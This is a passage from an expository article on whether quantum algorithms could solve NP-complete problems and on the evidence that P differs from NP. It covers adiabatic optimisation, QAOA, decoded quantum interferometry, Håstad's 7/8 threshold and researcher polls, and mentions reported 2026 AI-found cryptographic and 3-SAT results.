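At the sizes in use, however, the algorithm is much slower than known attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, examined the findings and agreed with Anthropic. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports the group's estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. This number has 302 digits, which matches the figure in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack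 quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) instead gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as a number of qubits. Anthropic also released a Lean formalisation of the main claims. A successful check would support the mathematics, but it wouldn't show whether later versions could become practical. The review group expects improvements soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

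If the result holds, it adds to the short list of large quantum speedups a problem that cryptographers had chosen because they expected it to resist quantum computers. The failure to find other fast quantum algorithms would then be somewhat weaker evidence that none exist. But the result wouldn't show that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems quickly. Dorit Aharonov and Regev showed two decades ago that approximate lattice problems of the kind behind these standards are in both NP and co-NP, so, like factoring, they are probably not NP-complete.

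Other results may still be unpublished. On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. The statement confirms that more than one company had disclosed discoveries, but not that anyone can factor numbers quickly.

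Even a polynomial-time factoring algorithm might not break RSA in practice. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of an algorithm that needs n¹⁰ steps. For a 2,048-bit key, this is 1.3 × 10³³ steps, or about 41 million years at a billion billion steps a second. Such an algorithm would leave P versus NP open, but it would still matter a great deal in theory, because the case against the extended Church-Turing thesis would lose factoring as evidence and rest mainly on the simulation of quantum systems.

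## The case that quantum methods could yet solve NP-complete problems

Nobody has proved that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Hadfield (2026), in *Quantum Approximation Complexity of Classical Optimization Problems*, has to assume that they cannot in order to derive limits on quantum optimisation. The √N bound on quantum search applies only to black-box search, which ignores the structure of a formula. For 25 years, researchers have tried to use that structure, in the form of the formula's clauses, to produce interference that favours satisfying assignments.

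### The adiabatic algorithm

In 2001 Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone, Sam Gutmann and three colleagues applied the adiabatic method, which Kieu borrowed for Hilbert's tenth problem, to NP-complete problems. For a logical formula, the final Hamiltonian gives each assignment an energy equal to the number of clauses it violates, so a satisfying assignment has energy 0. The computer starts in an equal superposition of all assignments and slowly changes the Hamiltonian into the final one. As in Kieu's scheme, the time needed grows roughly as 1/g², where g is the smallest energy gap along the way.

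Take the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂). Only 11 satisfies it, and each of the other three assignments breaks exactly one clause. Suppose the starting Hamiltonian gives energy 0 to the equal superposition and energy 1 to every state at right angles to it. When a fraction s of the run is over, the gap is √(1 − 3s(1 − s)):

| s | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 1 |

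The gap is ½ at its narrowest, so 1/g² is only 4. But if one of N assignments has energy 0 and all the others have energy 1, the smallest gap is 1/√N and 1/g² is N, which is no better than trying every assignment. Jérémie Roland and Nicolas Cerf showed that slowing down only near the narrowest point cuts the time to about √N, the same as Grover's search.

The energies in that example don't indicate how close a wrong assignment is to the right one. A formula that lists the value of each variable, such as x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃, is at the other extreme. If the starting Hamiltonian acts on each qubit separately, the gap never falls below 0.707, however many variables there are. Hard 3-SAT formulas are somewhere in between, and the early evidence was encouraging. Farhi and colleagues simulated the algorithm on random instances of exact cover, an NP-complete problem, with up to 20 bits. The typical running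 time grew only about as fast as the square of the number of bits.

Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Umesh Vazirani soon found a case where the method fails. In their example, the energy of a string is the number of 1s in it, except that among strings made mostly of 1s, the energy falls to its true minimum at the string of all 1s. The computer's state follows the broad slope towards all 0s. Near the end of the run, the string of all 1s becomes lower in energy, and the state has to tunnel to it by flipping nearly every bit. The gap there shrinks exponentially with the number of bits. If each flip contributed a factor of ⅓, for instance, 50 flips would give a gap of about 10⁻²⁴ and a running time of about 10⁴⁸.

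Larger random instances seem to have the same problem. In 2010 Peter Young, Sergey Knysh and Vadim Smelyanskiy studied exact cover with up to 256 bits. They found that some instances go through an abrupt transition, the usual sign of an exponentially small gap, and that the fraction of such instances grew with size. Boris Altshuler, Hari Krovi and Roland argued that year that this should be expected because a large random instance has many nearly perfect assignments that differ in many bits, and their energies cross near the end of the run.

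These results concern particular routes from the starting Hamiltonian to the final one. Farhi, Peter Shor and others found that choosing the starting Hamiltonian at random could remove the tiny gap from an example they had built. In 2004, Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved that the adiabatic method, with suitable Hamiltonians, can do anything a quantum circuit can with only a polynomial slowdown. Ruling out every efficient adiabatic algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore mean proving that NP is not contained in BQP.

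D-Wave sells quantum annealers, which carry out a rough version of the process at a low but non-zero temperature. In 2014 Troels Rønnow and colleagues tested a 503-qubit model on spin glasses, networks of magnets with conflicting interactions, and found no evidence of a quantum speedup. In 2025 Humberto Munoz-Bauza and Daniel Lidar reported better scaling than a leading classical method on a family of spin glasses, but for energies at least 1 per cent above the minimum, whereas solving an NP-complete problem requires the exact minimum.

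### QAOA and faster exponential search

The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA), which Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann published in 2014, replaces the slow change with a fixed number of layers. Each layer rotates the amplitude of every assignment by an angle proportional to the number of clauses that assignment breaks, then mixes the amplitudes of assignments that differ in a few bits. A classical computer chooses the two angles for each layer. With enough layers and small enough angles, QAOA approximates the adiabatic algorithm, so it will eventually find a solution, but it is not known how the total work grows with the size of the problem.

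The best evidence for a quantum advantage comes from random 8-SAT, in which each clause has eight literals. In *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that the time to solve a formula with n variables grows as 1.23ⁿ for the quantum algorithm QAOA with 14 layers, and as 1.25ⁿ for WalkSATlm, a strong classical solver. Combining QAOA with amplitude amplification, a generalisation of Grover's method, reduces this to 1.11ⁿ. Twenty extra variables then multiply the running time by about 8, compared with 87 for the classical solver. The figures come from an analysis of large instances and simulations of smaller ones, and neither method has a guarantee for every formula.

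A quantum computer would overtake WalkSATlm at about 179 variables, after 15 hours on roughly 74 million physical qubits, though it would still take exponential time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that use slightly subexponential classical algorithms for k-SAT. A subexponential algorithm eventually beats 1.11ⁿ, but perhaps only on formulas too large to write down. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), one of the bounds beats trying all assignments only when the logarithm of the number of clauses exceeds 8,000.

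Another quantum method speeds up backtracking, which sets variables one at a time and abandons a branch as soon as a clause fails. Ashley Montanaro showed that if the classical program explores a tree with S nodes, a quantum walk can find a solution in about √S steps, apart from a factor polynomial in the number of variables. The quantum walk still uses the clauses to rule out branches, but if S grows exponentially, so does √S. In 2019 Earl Campbell, Ankur Khurana and Montanaro estimated that such methods could solve some random satisfiability and colouring problems more than 100,000 times faster, under very optimistic assumptions about hardware. The advantage disappeared when they included the classical processing that error correction then required.

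Short-path algorithms are designed to beat the square-root speedup of Grover's search. They add a weak term that favours the lowest-energy assignments and jump straight to the ground state of the combined Hamiltonian. This state contains more of the optimal assignment than an equal superposition does, so amplitude amplification takes fewer rounds. On random spin problems of moderate size, the running time grew roughly as 2^(0.43n), compared with 2^(0.5n) for Grover's search. For 100 variables this is a factor of 128. But Kammerlander and colleagues note that François Le Gall and Suguru Tamaki have since found classical algorithms with better proven exponents for the problems used in the original short-path analyses.

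### Why approximate answers can be just as hard

Many quantum optimisation papers aim for a good solution rather than a perfect one, but for some problems that can be just as hard. If every clause of a formula contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies ⅞ of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that beating this fraction by any fixed margin on every satisfiable formula of this kind is NP-hard. A quantum algorithm that did so in polynomial time would therefore put all of NP inside BQP.

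Current guarantees are far from that. The MaxCut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. For networks with three links at every point, Hadfield reports that QAOA achieves on average at least 69 per cent of the best possible cut with one layer and about 76 per cent with two. A classical algorithm guarantees 93 per cent. More layers improve QAOA's results, but it is not known whether any quantum algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee on MaxCut than classical ones.

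### Decoded quantum interferometry

Jordan, Shutty and colleagues introduced a quite different method in *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. Decoded quantum interferometry, or DQI, applies to lists of constraints on sums of variables, where the aim is to satisfy as many as possible. Like Shor's algorithm, it uses a Fourier transform to produce the interference.

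A small example uses arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The equations are x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. No assignment satisfies all three. The assignment 00 satisfies none of them, and each of the others satisfies two. DQI goes through these steps:

1. Prepare a superposition of selections from the list: no equation, with amplitude 3, and each single equation, with amplitude 1. (Dividing everything by √12 makes the squares add up to 1.)
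2. Flip the sign of a selection if its equation has a 1 on the right-hand side. All three single selections now have amplitude −1.
3. In a second set of qubits, record which variables the selection contains: 00 for no equation, 10 for x₁, 01 for x₂ and 11 for x₁ + x₂.
4. Work out the selection from this record and use the result to erase the first set of qubits.
5. Apply a Hadamard gate to each remaining qubit.

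The last step combines the amplitudes as follows, again leaving out a common factor:

| Assignment | Equations satisfied | From 00 | From 10 | From 01 | From 11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 01 | 2 | +3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | +3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| 11 | 2 | +3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 4 |

A measurement never returns 00 and returns each of the best assignments with probability ⅓.

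Step 4 is the difficult one. Without it, each amplitude would carry a label showing which selection it came from, and amplitudes with different labels can't cancel. In the example, each of the four selections leaves a different record. For a long list, however, strong interference needs selections of up to ℓ equations, and the record contains only the sum of their left-hand sides. Recovering the selection from this sum is the same task as correcting up to ℓ errors in a transmitted message. Engineers have excellent decoders for some error-correcting codes, but decoding in general is NP-hard. DQI replaces an optimisation problem with a decoding problem, which helps only if the decoding is easier.

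The clearest success is optimal polynomial intersection, or OPI. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, and each of the points 1 to p − 1 has a list of allowed values, here about half of the p possibilities. The task is to find a polynomial with n coefficients whose value is on the list at as many points as possible. The corresponding code is a Reed–Solomon code, for which a fast classical decoder can correct about n/2 errors. For m constraints, the fraction that DQI satisfies on average is

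½ + √((ℓ/m)(1 − ℓ/m))

If n is a tenth of p, ℓ/m is 1/20 and the fraction is about 0.718. Prange's algorithm, the best classical polynomial-time method that Jordan and colleagues found, fits a polynomial to allowed values at n of the points. At each of the other points, the polynomial's value has a one-half chance of being allowed, so the algorithm satisfies 0.1 + 0.9 × ½ = 0.55 of the constraints on average. Known classical methods need exponential time to do better.

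Kammerlander and colleagues still listed Prange's algorithm as the best polynomial-time classical method in October 2026. They cite an estimate that a classically intractable instance would take about 5.7 million Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive three-qubit operations. Aaronson includes DQI among the known superpolynomial speedups. A gap has also been proven for the case where the allowed values are in a black box. Hadfield describes a theorem by Kramer and colleagues about a related problem. For one setting of its parameters, classical algorithms need more than polynomially many queries to exceed a fraction of 0.65, while DQI reaches about 0.857.

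None of this makes OPI NP-complete, and DQI doesn't solve it perfectly. In the example with n = p/10, a polynomial that satisfies every constraint probably exists, but no known efficient algorithm finds it. *On Worst-Case Optimal Polynomial Intersection* (Sun and Wootters, 2026) proves that better solutions than DQI's exist even for the worst lists, if n/m is large enough. *Worst-Case Quantum Algorithm for Optimal Polynomial Intersection Beyond Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) improves on DQI by using list decoding, in which a decoder may return several candidates.

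DQI has done much worse on problems with less algebraic structure. Jordan and colleagues tried it on 50,000 sparse equations in 31,216 variables, chosen to suit DQI. It would satisfy at least 83.1 per cent of them. Simulated annealing, a standard classical method, reached 76.4 per cent in 8 seconds, the time DQI's decoder took. It needed 73 hours on five processor cores to match DQI. But the researchers then wrote a specialised classical program that reached 88 per cent in seven minutes.

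Others have since found classical answers for whole families of problems. Parekh (2025), in *No Quantum Advantage in Decoded Quantum Interferometry for MaxCut*, showed that classical computers can easily solve MaxCut on the networks behind an earlier DQI guarantee. *Cycle Codes and Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) improved DQI's results for constraints on two variables, but not enough to beat the best classical algorithms.

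The most general answer so far came in November 2026 from Augustino, Chakrabarti and colleagues. In *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders*, they studied random sparse instances with at least three variables in each constraint. They proved that local decoders, which estimate each symbol of the message from a small neighbourhood of related constraints, fail beyond a certain threshold, even if they use quantum measurements. Simple classical algorithms should reach the same threshold, but this half of the argument relies on a conjecture from statistical physics, which the team's simulations support. An efficient decoder that uses the whole code at once might still give DQI an advantage on these instances, but nobody has one that works in the range where it would be needed.

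### Changes to quantum mechanics that would be enough

In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that quantum computers could solve NP-complete problems if quantum mechanics were slightly nonlinear. In ordinary quantum mechanics, a gate never changes the angle between two states. A nonlinear operation could widen the angle between two nearly identical states.

Suppose s of a formula's N assignments satisfy it. A quantum computer puts all the assignments in an equal superposition, records each one's truth value in an extra qubit, then applies Hadamard gates to the variable qubits and measures them. With probability at least ½, they all read 0. The extra qubit then has amplitudes proportional to N − s for 0 and s for 1. If the formula has no solution, this qubit is exactly 0. If it has one solution among 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, the qubit differs from 0 by an angle of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is far too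 small to detect. But an operation that doubled the angle would make the difference obvious after about 100 repetitions.

This version would also double any error in the qubit, so the preparation would have to be almost perfect. More seriously, experiments have found no sign of nonlinearity. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski also showed that adding it to quantum mechanics in the obvious way would allow faster-than-light signals.

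Postselection, the ability to choose a measurement's outcome and continue as if it had occurred, would also be enough to solve NP-complete problems. A computer with this power could prepare a superposition of all assignments, each paired with the formula's truth value, postselect on "true" and read off a solution. To handle formulas without a solution, it could add a dummy entry with a thousandth of the probability of a single assignment and postselect on "true or dummy". If the dummy comes up, the formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable.

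Aaronson worked out the full power of this in 2005. PostBQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer with free postselection solves in polynomial time. PP is the class of problems that a randomised computer answers correctly in polynomial time with probability above ½, by however small a margin. A typical problem in PP is whether fewer than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Aaronson proved that

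PostBQP = PP

To show that PostBQP contains PP, he starts from the same qubit with amplitudes N − s and s. A few gates and one postselection turn these into amplitudes proportional to s and r(N − 2s), where the programmer chooses r. The second amplitude is positive exactly when fewer than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. For N = 8, s = 3 and r = 1, the amplitudes have the ratio 3 to 2, and measuring the qubit after a Hadamard gate gives 0 with probability 25/26. For s = 5, the ratio is 5 to −2 and the probability is 9/58. The programmer doesn't know s, but can try a polynomial number of values of r. If fewer than half of the assignments satisfy the formula, one of those values gives 0 with high probability. Otherwise, no value gives 0 with probability above ½. (The case s = 0 needs a small adjustment.) The proof of the other half of the theorem uses sums over paths, much like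 the proof that BQP lies inside PSPACE.

PP contains NP and is probably much larger. But in practice, postselection means discarding every run that gives the wrong outcome, which for SAT is no faster than guessing assignments at random.

### Infeasibility as a physical principle

In his 2005 essay *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson proposed treating the infeasibility of NP-complete problems as a physical principle, somewhat like the second law of thermodynamics or the impossibility of sending signals faster than light. Under this principle, if a proposed theory of physics let people solve such problems efficiently, that would count as evidence against the theory.

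The essay reviews many proposals that seem to get round the limit. One uses soap films, which are supposed to find the shortest network connecting a set of pegs between two glass plates. Aaronson tried this and found that, with more than a few pegs, the film sometimes settled into a longer network. It had become stuck in a good but not optimal state, as the adiabatic algorithm can. The principle would also give a reason why quantum mechanics is linear, since even a small nonlinearity might make NP-complete problems easy. Computers with closed timelike curves would also violate the principle.

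The obvious objection is that using the principle to argue against a quantum circuit for 3-SAT would be circular. The principle is false even for ordinary computers if P equals NP, and it is false under standard quantum mechanics if NP lies inside BQP. The failure of soap films and the absence of nonlinearity are reasons to doubt exotic physics, but they provide very little evidence about whether a clever quantum circuit for 3-SAT exists.

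Aaronson's comparison with the second law reasonably describes how scientists come to trust a principle, because people also believed the second law after many failed attempts to build perpetual motion machines. But physicists later explained the second law by the statistics of large numbers of particles, and nobody has derived the hardness of NP-complete problems from anything more basic. Failed attempts alone can mislead, since a physicist in 1993 could have proposed the infeasibility of factoring as a law of nature, and Shor's algorithm would have contradicted it a year later.

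## The case that P differs from NP

Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT. Nobody has proved this. The case for it consists of one related theorem and several kinds of indirect evidence, some of which overlap.

### What the question asks

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the question with an example from Facebook in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The task is to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form about 10²²²⁹ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

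Strictly speaking, trying every group of 300 takes polynomial time, since n users form fewer than n³⁰⁰ such groups. But the NP-complete problem Clique takes both the network and the group size k as input, and no single polynomial bounds the time needed to try every group for all k. P equals NP if and only if some algorithm, known or unknown, solves Clique for every network and every k within one polynomial time bound, such as n⁵.

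One such algorithm would settle the question, because every problem in NP can be translated into Clique and the combined running time stays polynomial. For example, if a translation turns an input of length n into a network of size n², and the algorithm takes m³ steps on a network of size m, then solving the original problem takes about (n²)³ = n⁶ steps, plus the time for the translation.

### How a computation becomes a formula

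Stephen Cook in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently soon afterwards, showed how to translate any problem in NP into SAT. This gave them the first NP-complete problem without needing a known one to translate from. Every problem in NP has a checker, a Turing machine that reads the input and a proposed solution and accepts or rejects in polynomial time. The Cook–Levin translation turns the question "does any solution make the checker accept?" into a formula.

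Take a toy checker that reads two bits and accepts if either is 1. It starts on the first bit in state q. If it reads 0, it moves right, and if it reads 1, it goes into the accepting state A and stays there. Its run on the bits 01 looks like this, where "q0" means that the machine is on this square in state q and the square holds a 0:

| Time | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q0 | 1 | blank |
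| 1 | 0 | q1 | blank |
| 2 | 0 | A1 | blank |

A cell of the table can contain 0, 1 or a blank, either alone or together with q or A, which makes nine possibilities. The formula has one variable for each cell and each possibility, or 81 in all. Its clauses impose four conditions:

- Each cell has exactly one content.
- The top row is a legal starting position, with the machine in state q on square 1. The two bits may be anything.
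- Each cell below the top row follows by the machine's rules from the cell above it and that cell's neighbours.
- The state A appears in the bottom row.

One clause of the third kind ensures that if square 1 contains q0 and square 2 contains 1 at time 0, then square 2 contains q1 at time 1:

¬(square 1 is q0 at time 0) ∨ ¬(square 2 is 1 at time 0) ∨ (square 2 is q1 at time 1)

An assignment that satisfies the whole formula describes a complete accepting run, and its top row contains a solution. Here the top row can hold only 01, 10 or 11. For Clique, the top row would also contain the network and k, and further clauses would fix those bits.

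The formula stays small because a Turing machine changes only the square it is on. Each clause of the third kind therefore involves at most four cells, however long the run is. A checker that takes 1,000 steps has a table of about a million cells, and one that takes n³ steps has about n⁶, which is still polynomial. To reduce SAT to 3-SAT, one splits long clauses by adding new variables. For example, (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) becomes (a ∨ b ∨ z) ∧ (¬z ∨ c ∨ d).

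### The time hierarchy theorem and P ≠ EXP

Mathematicians can prove that some decidable problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. EXP is the class of problems solvable in at most 2^p(n) steps, where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial. It contains NP, because a program with that much time can test every possible solution. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, implies that P ≠ EXP.

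The proof is the halting argument with a clock. Let D be a program whose input is the text of a program p followed by any number of zeros, with total length n. D does the following:

1. Run p on this same input for 2ⁿ steps.
2. If p has answered "yes" by then, answer "no". Otherwise, answer "yes".

D always stops, and the simulation slows it only modestly, so the problem it solves is in EXP. Now suppose that some program p solves the same problem in n¹⁰⁰ steps. For short inputs, n¹⁰⁰ is more than 2ⁿ, so D may run out of time before p finishes. But 2ⁿ overtakes n¹⁰⁰ at about n = 1,000, and the zeros can make the input as long as necessary. D then finishes simulating p and gives the opposite answer, so p is wrong about that input. The same argument works for any other polynomial.

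The full theorem makes finer distinctions. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². Not all the hard problems are artificial. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that every problem in EXP can be translated into a version of chess on an n × n board, so deciding who wins from a given position provably takes more than polynomial time.

This technique, called diagonalisation, works because D can run every polynomial-time program to the end. A problem in NP needs a checker with a fixed polynomial time limit. If the limit is n⁵, the checker can't finish running a program that takes n⁶ steps, and nobody knows how a supplied solution could make up for the missing time. (A later section explains a more general obstacle to this approach.)

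The theorem still says something about the classes in between:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP

The two ends differ, so at least one of the three inclusions must be strict. Most researchers expect all three to be strict, but nobody has proved it for any particular one.

### Fifty-five years without an algorithm

Researchers have encountered NP-complete problems in scheduling, chip design, biology and many other fields since the early 1970s, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of claimed solutions to P versus NP, none of which has been accepted. Of the 116 claims up to September 2016, *our thoughts on pnp* (2020) counted 62 for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP.

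An obvious objection is that attempts to prove P ≠ NP have failed too, which should presumably count against P ≠ NP if the failure to find a fast algorithm counts against P = NP. Nobody can even show that SAT needs more than n² steps. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow includes that among the simpler problems he suggests trying first, and he expects anyone who tries it to fail.

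Fortnow answers that the two tasks are very different. One algorithm would be enough to show that P = NP, while a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every algorithm, including ones that don't seem to search for anything. He gives a joke example from Gasarch, an algorithm that computes numbers called eigenvalues from the table of who is friends with whom and announces a clique if two eigenvalues at prime positions in the list are far enough apart. It doesn't work, but a proof would still have to exclude it. A reader objected under the post that the halting proof also excludes infinitely many algorithms, in only a few lines. The reader is right, so the number of algorithms can't be the whole difficulty. The difficulty is the time limit, which prevents the program D from running longer than the algorithms it has to contradict.

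A long failure to prove P ≠ NP is roughly what we should expect if it is true, because the one technique that works for EXP fails for NP. A long failure to find a fast algorithm is more surprising if P = NP, though how much more is a matter of judgement. Someone who starts at even odds might think there is a one in three chance that nobody would have found a fast algorithm by now if one existed, and a nine in ten chance that nobody would have proved P ≠ NP by now if it were true. Their confidence in P ≠ NP should then be 73 per cent. To reach 99 per cent with the other estimates unchanged, they would have to put the chance of overlooking an existing algorithm at about 1 in 110.

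The failure to find a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem is limited evidence that none exists, because researchers do overlook algorithms. In October 2026, AI systems found subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT, which most specialists had not expected and which contradicted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The number of NP-complete problems also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each of these problems can be translated into any other, so thousands of failures are in a sense one failure, although people in different fields used different tools.

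The history of other problems offers somewhat better support. After long searches, researchers showed in 1979 that linear programming is in P, and in 2002 that testing whether a number is prime is too. Mathematicians already had a hint in both cases, because they knew short certificates for the no-answers as well as the yes-answers. Nobody has found short certificates of both kinds for an NP-complete problem.

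### Håstad's 7/8 threshold

Another argument comes from approximation, discussed in the previous section. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies ⅞ of the clauses on average. Håstad proved that doing better by any fixed margin on every satisfiable formula is NP-hard. The two results come from quite separate research.

On the algorithm side, no luck is necessary. A program can set the variables one at a time and always choose the value that leaves the higher average. Take the four-clause formula from the background section:

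(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₅) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₅) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ ¬x₅)

| Choice | Average if true | Average if false | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3.5 | 3.5 | true |
| x₂ | 3.625 | 3.375 | true |
| x₃ | 3.5 | 3.75 | false |
| x₄ | 4 | 3.5 | true |

The average before any choice is 4 × ⅞ = 3.5. At each step, the current average is halfway between the averages that the two choices would give, so the better choice never lowers it. Once every variable is set, the average is the number of satisfied clauses. The program therefore always satisfies at least ⅞ of the clauses, and in this example it satisfies all four.

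Proving hardness requires a much stronger translation than Cook and Levin's. In their formula, a run that ends in rejection may break only one clause out of millions, the one that requires the state A. An algorithm that satisfied 99 per cent of the clauses would therefore not show whether an accepting run exists. The PCP theorem of 1992 solves this problem by rewriting solutions so redundantly that any false one has errors almost everywhere. A checker that reads a few random bits then has a good chance of finding an error. Each possible check becomes a small group of clauses, and a false solution breaks at least a fixed fraction of all the clauses.

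Håstad refined the spot checks until the fraction was as large as it could be. For any problem in NP and a margin of, say, half a per cent, his translation produces a formula. If the answer to the problem is yes, some assignment satisfies every clause, but if the answer is no, no assignment satisfies more than 88 per cent of them. A fast algorithm that always satisfied 89 per cent of the clauses in a satisfiable formula would distinguish the two cases, which would put all of NP in P.

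Algorithms can therefore guarantee 87.5 per cent of the clauses, and guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard. Set Cover, where the goal is to find the fewest sets from a list that together contain all n items, has a similar threshold. Repeatedly taking the set with the most uncovered items uses at most about ln n times the minimum number of sets, and guaranteeing any smaller constant multiple of ln n is NP-hard. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture claimed in October 2026 would, if correct, add many more such thresholds. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could satisfy every clause of a satisfiable formula, and 87.5 per cent would not be a real limit. It would then be odd for so many known algorithms to stop exactly where the hardness results begin.

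But this is partly the old argument that nobody has found an efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem, since any efficient algorithm that crossed one of these thresholds would solve one. Håstad's theorem would also remain true if P = NP. The thresholds do add many more ways that someone could have proved P = NP by accident. People who design approximation algorithms usually just want better approximations, and many of them work on problems where a slight improvement would have been enough.

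### The collapse of the polynomial hierarchy

If P = NP, many problems that seem harder than NP would also be in P. One such problem is deciding whether some circuit with at most k gates gives the same output as a given circuit on every input. A proposed circuit isn't quick to check, because comparing the two on all 100-bit inputs would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests. The problem has the form "does a y exist such that, for all z, a quick check succeeds?", where y is the proposed circuit and z is an input. NP problems have only the "exists" part. Each further alternation between "exists" and "for all" gives a higher level of the polynomial hierarchy.

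Suppose P = NP. An input that makes the two circuits differ is easy to check, so asking whether one exists is an NP question, and a fast algorithm can answer it. Reversing the answer tells us whether the circuits agree on every input. A proposed smaller circuit is therefore quick to check, which puts the original question in NP and so in P. Repeating this argument removes one alternation at a time until the whole hierarchy collapses to P. If each step squared the running time, a question with ten alternations would take n¹⁰²⁴ steps, which is impractical but still polynomial. The argument doesn't extend to games in which the number of moves grows with the size of the board, so PSPACE might still be larger than P.

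Most theorists find this collapse implausible. In *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, Gasarch (2019) reported a poll in which 88 of the 103 people who answered a question about the hierarchy thought that it doesn't collapse at any level. But similar intuitions have failed before. In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi separately proved that when a machine that may guess can solve a problem with very little memory, the problem's no-answers have the same kind of certificates as its yes-answers. Most people had expected the opposite, and a hierarchy built on that expectation collapsed. The collapse argument shows how much P = NP would imply, but it persuades only those who already have some reason to think that the levels are different.

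### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Modern cryptography depends on such functions, and multiplying two large primes is a candidate. None could exist if P = NP. Suppose we want to find a 256-bit input for which a function gives the output y. We can first ask whether some input that starts with 0 gives y. This is an NP question, because we can verify a "yes" quickly by running the function on such an input. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could therefore answer it and reveal a possible first bit. Another 255 such questions would reveal the rest.

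So a proof that any one-way function exists would prove P ≠ NP. The evidence that they exist is again that nobody has managed to invert the good candidates, though here a different group of people has tried, with strong motives that include money and espionage. But a system can stay secure in daily use whether inverting its function takes exponential time or n¹⁰⁰ steps. In Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), the cryptographer Nicky Mouha similarly says that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, but not necessarily in practice.

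Researchers are also much less sure about individual candidates than about P ≠ NP. In Gasarch's 2019 poll, 35 per cent thought that factoring is in P, and Peter Shor commented that he saw no real reason why it shouldn't be. Aaronson expects new algorithms from AI companies to break some current cryptosystems, which would make the remaining candidates look less safe. But P could differ from NP even if every candidate failed, because NP-complete problems only have to be hard in the worst case, while cryptography needs problems that are hard in nearly every case.

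### Polls and stated confidence

Gasarch has asked researchers for their opinions three times. The years below are those of publication.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Undecided, other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 (9%) | 30 (30%) |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 (8%) | 14 (9%) |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 (12%) | 0 |

The undecided group accounts for most of the change in these figures, although people often cite the figures as a sign of growing confidence, as *Guess Which Way* (2024) does. Among respondents who chose a side, 87 per cent chose P ≠ NP in 2002, 91 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. The 2019 poll used an online form with only "yes" and "no" as options, and Gasarch suspects that this discouraged other answers.

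The samples weren't random either. For the first poll, Gasarch (2002) posted to newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he had. In the 2019 poll, he separately counted respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem. Of these, 99 per cent chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87 per cent of everyone else. Expertise may explain the difference, but people who doubt that P ≠ NP may also be less likely to spend a career trying to prove it.

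The 2019 poll also asked people who believed P ≠ NP what they would guess if three respected experts told them that the problem had been resolved, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 72 would still guess P ≠ NP and 17 would switch to P = NP. Gasarch was surprised that so few would switch, and said he would switch himself. He reasoned that an algorithm could turn up at any time, while a proof of P ≠ NP seemed very far away.

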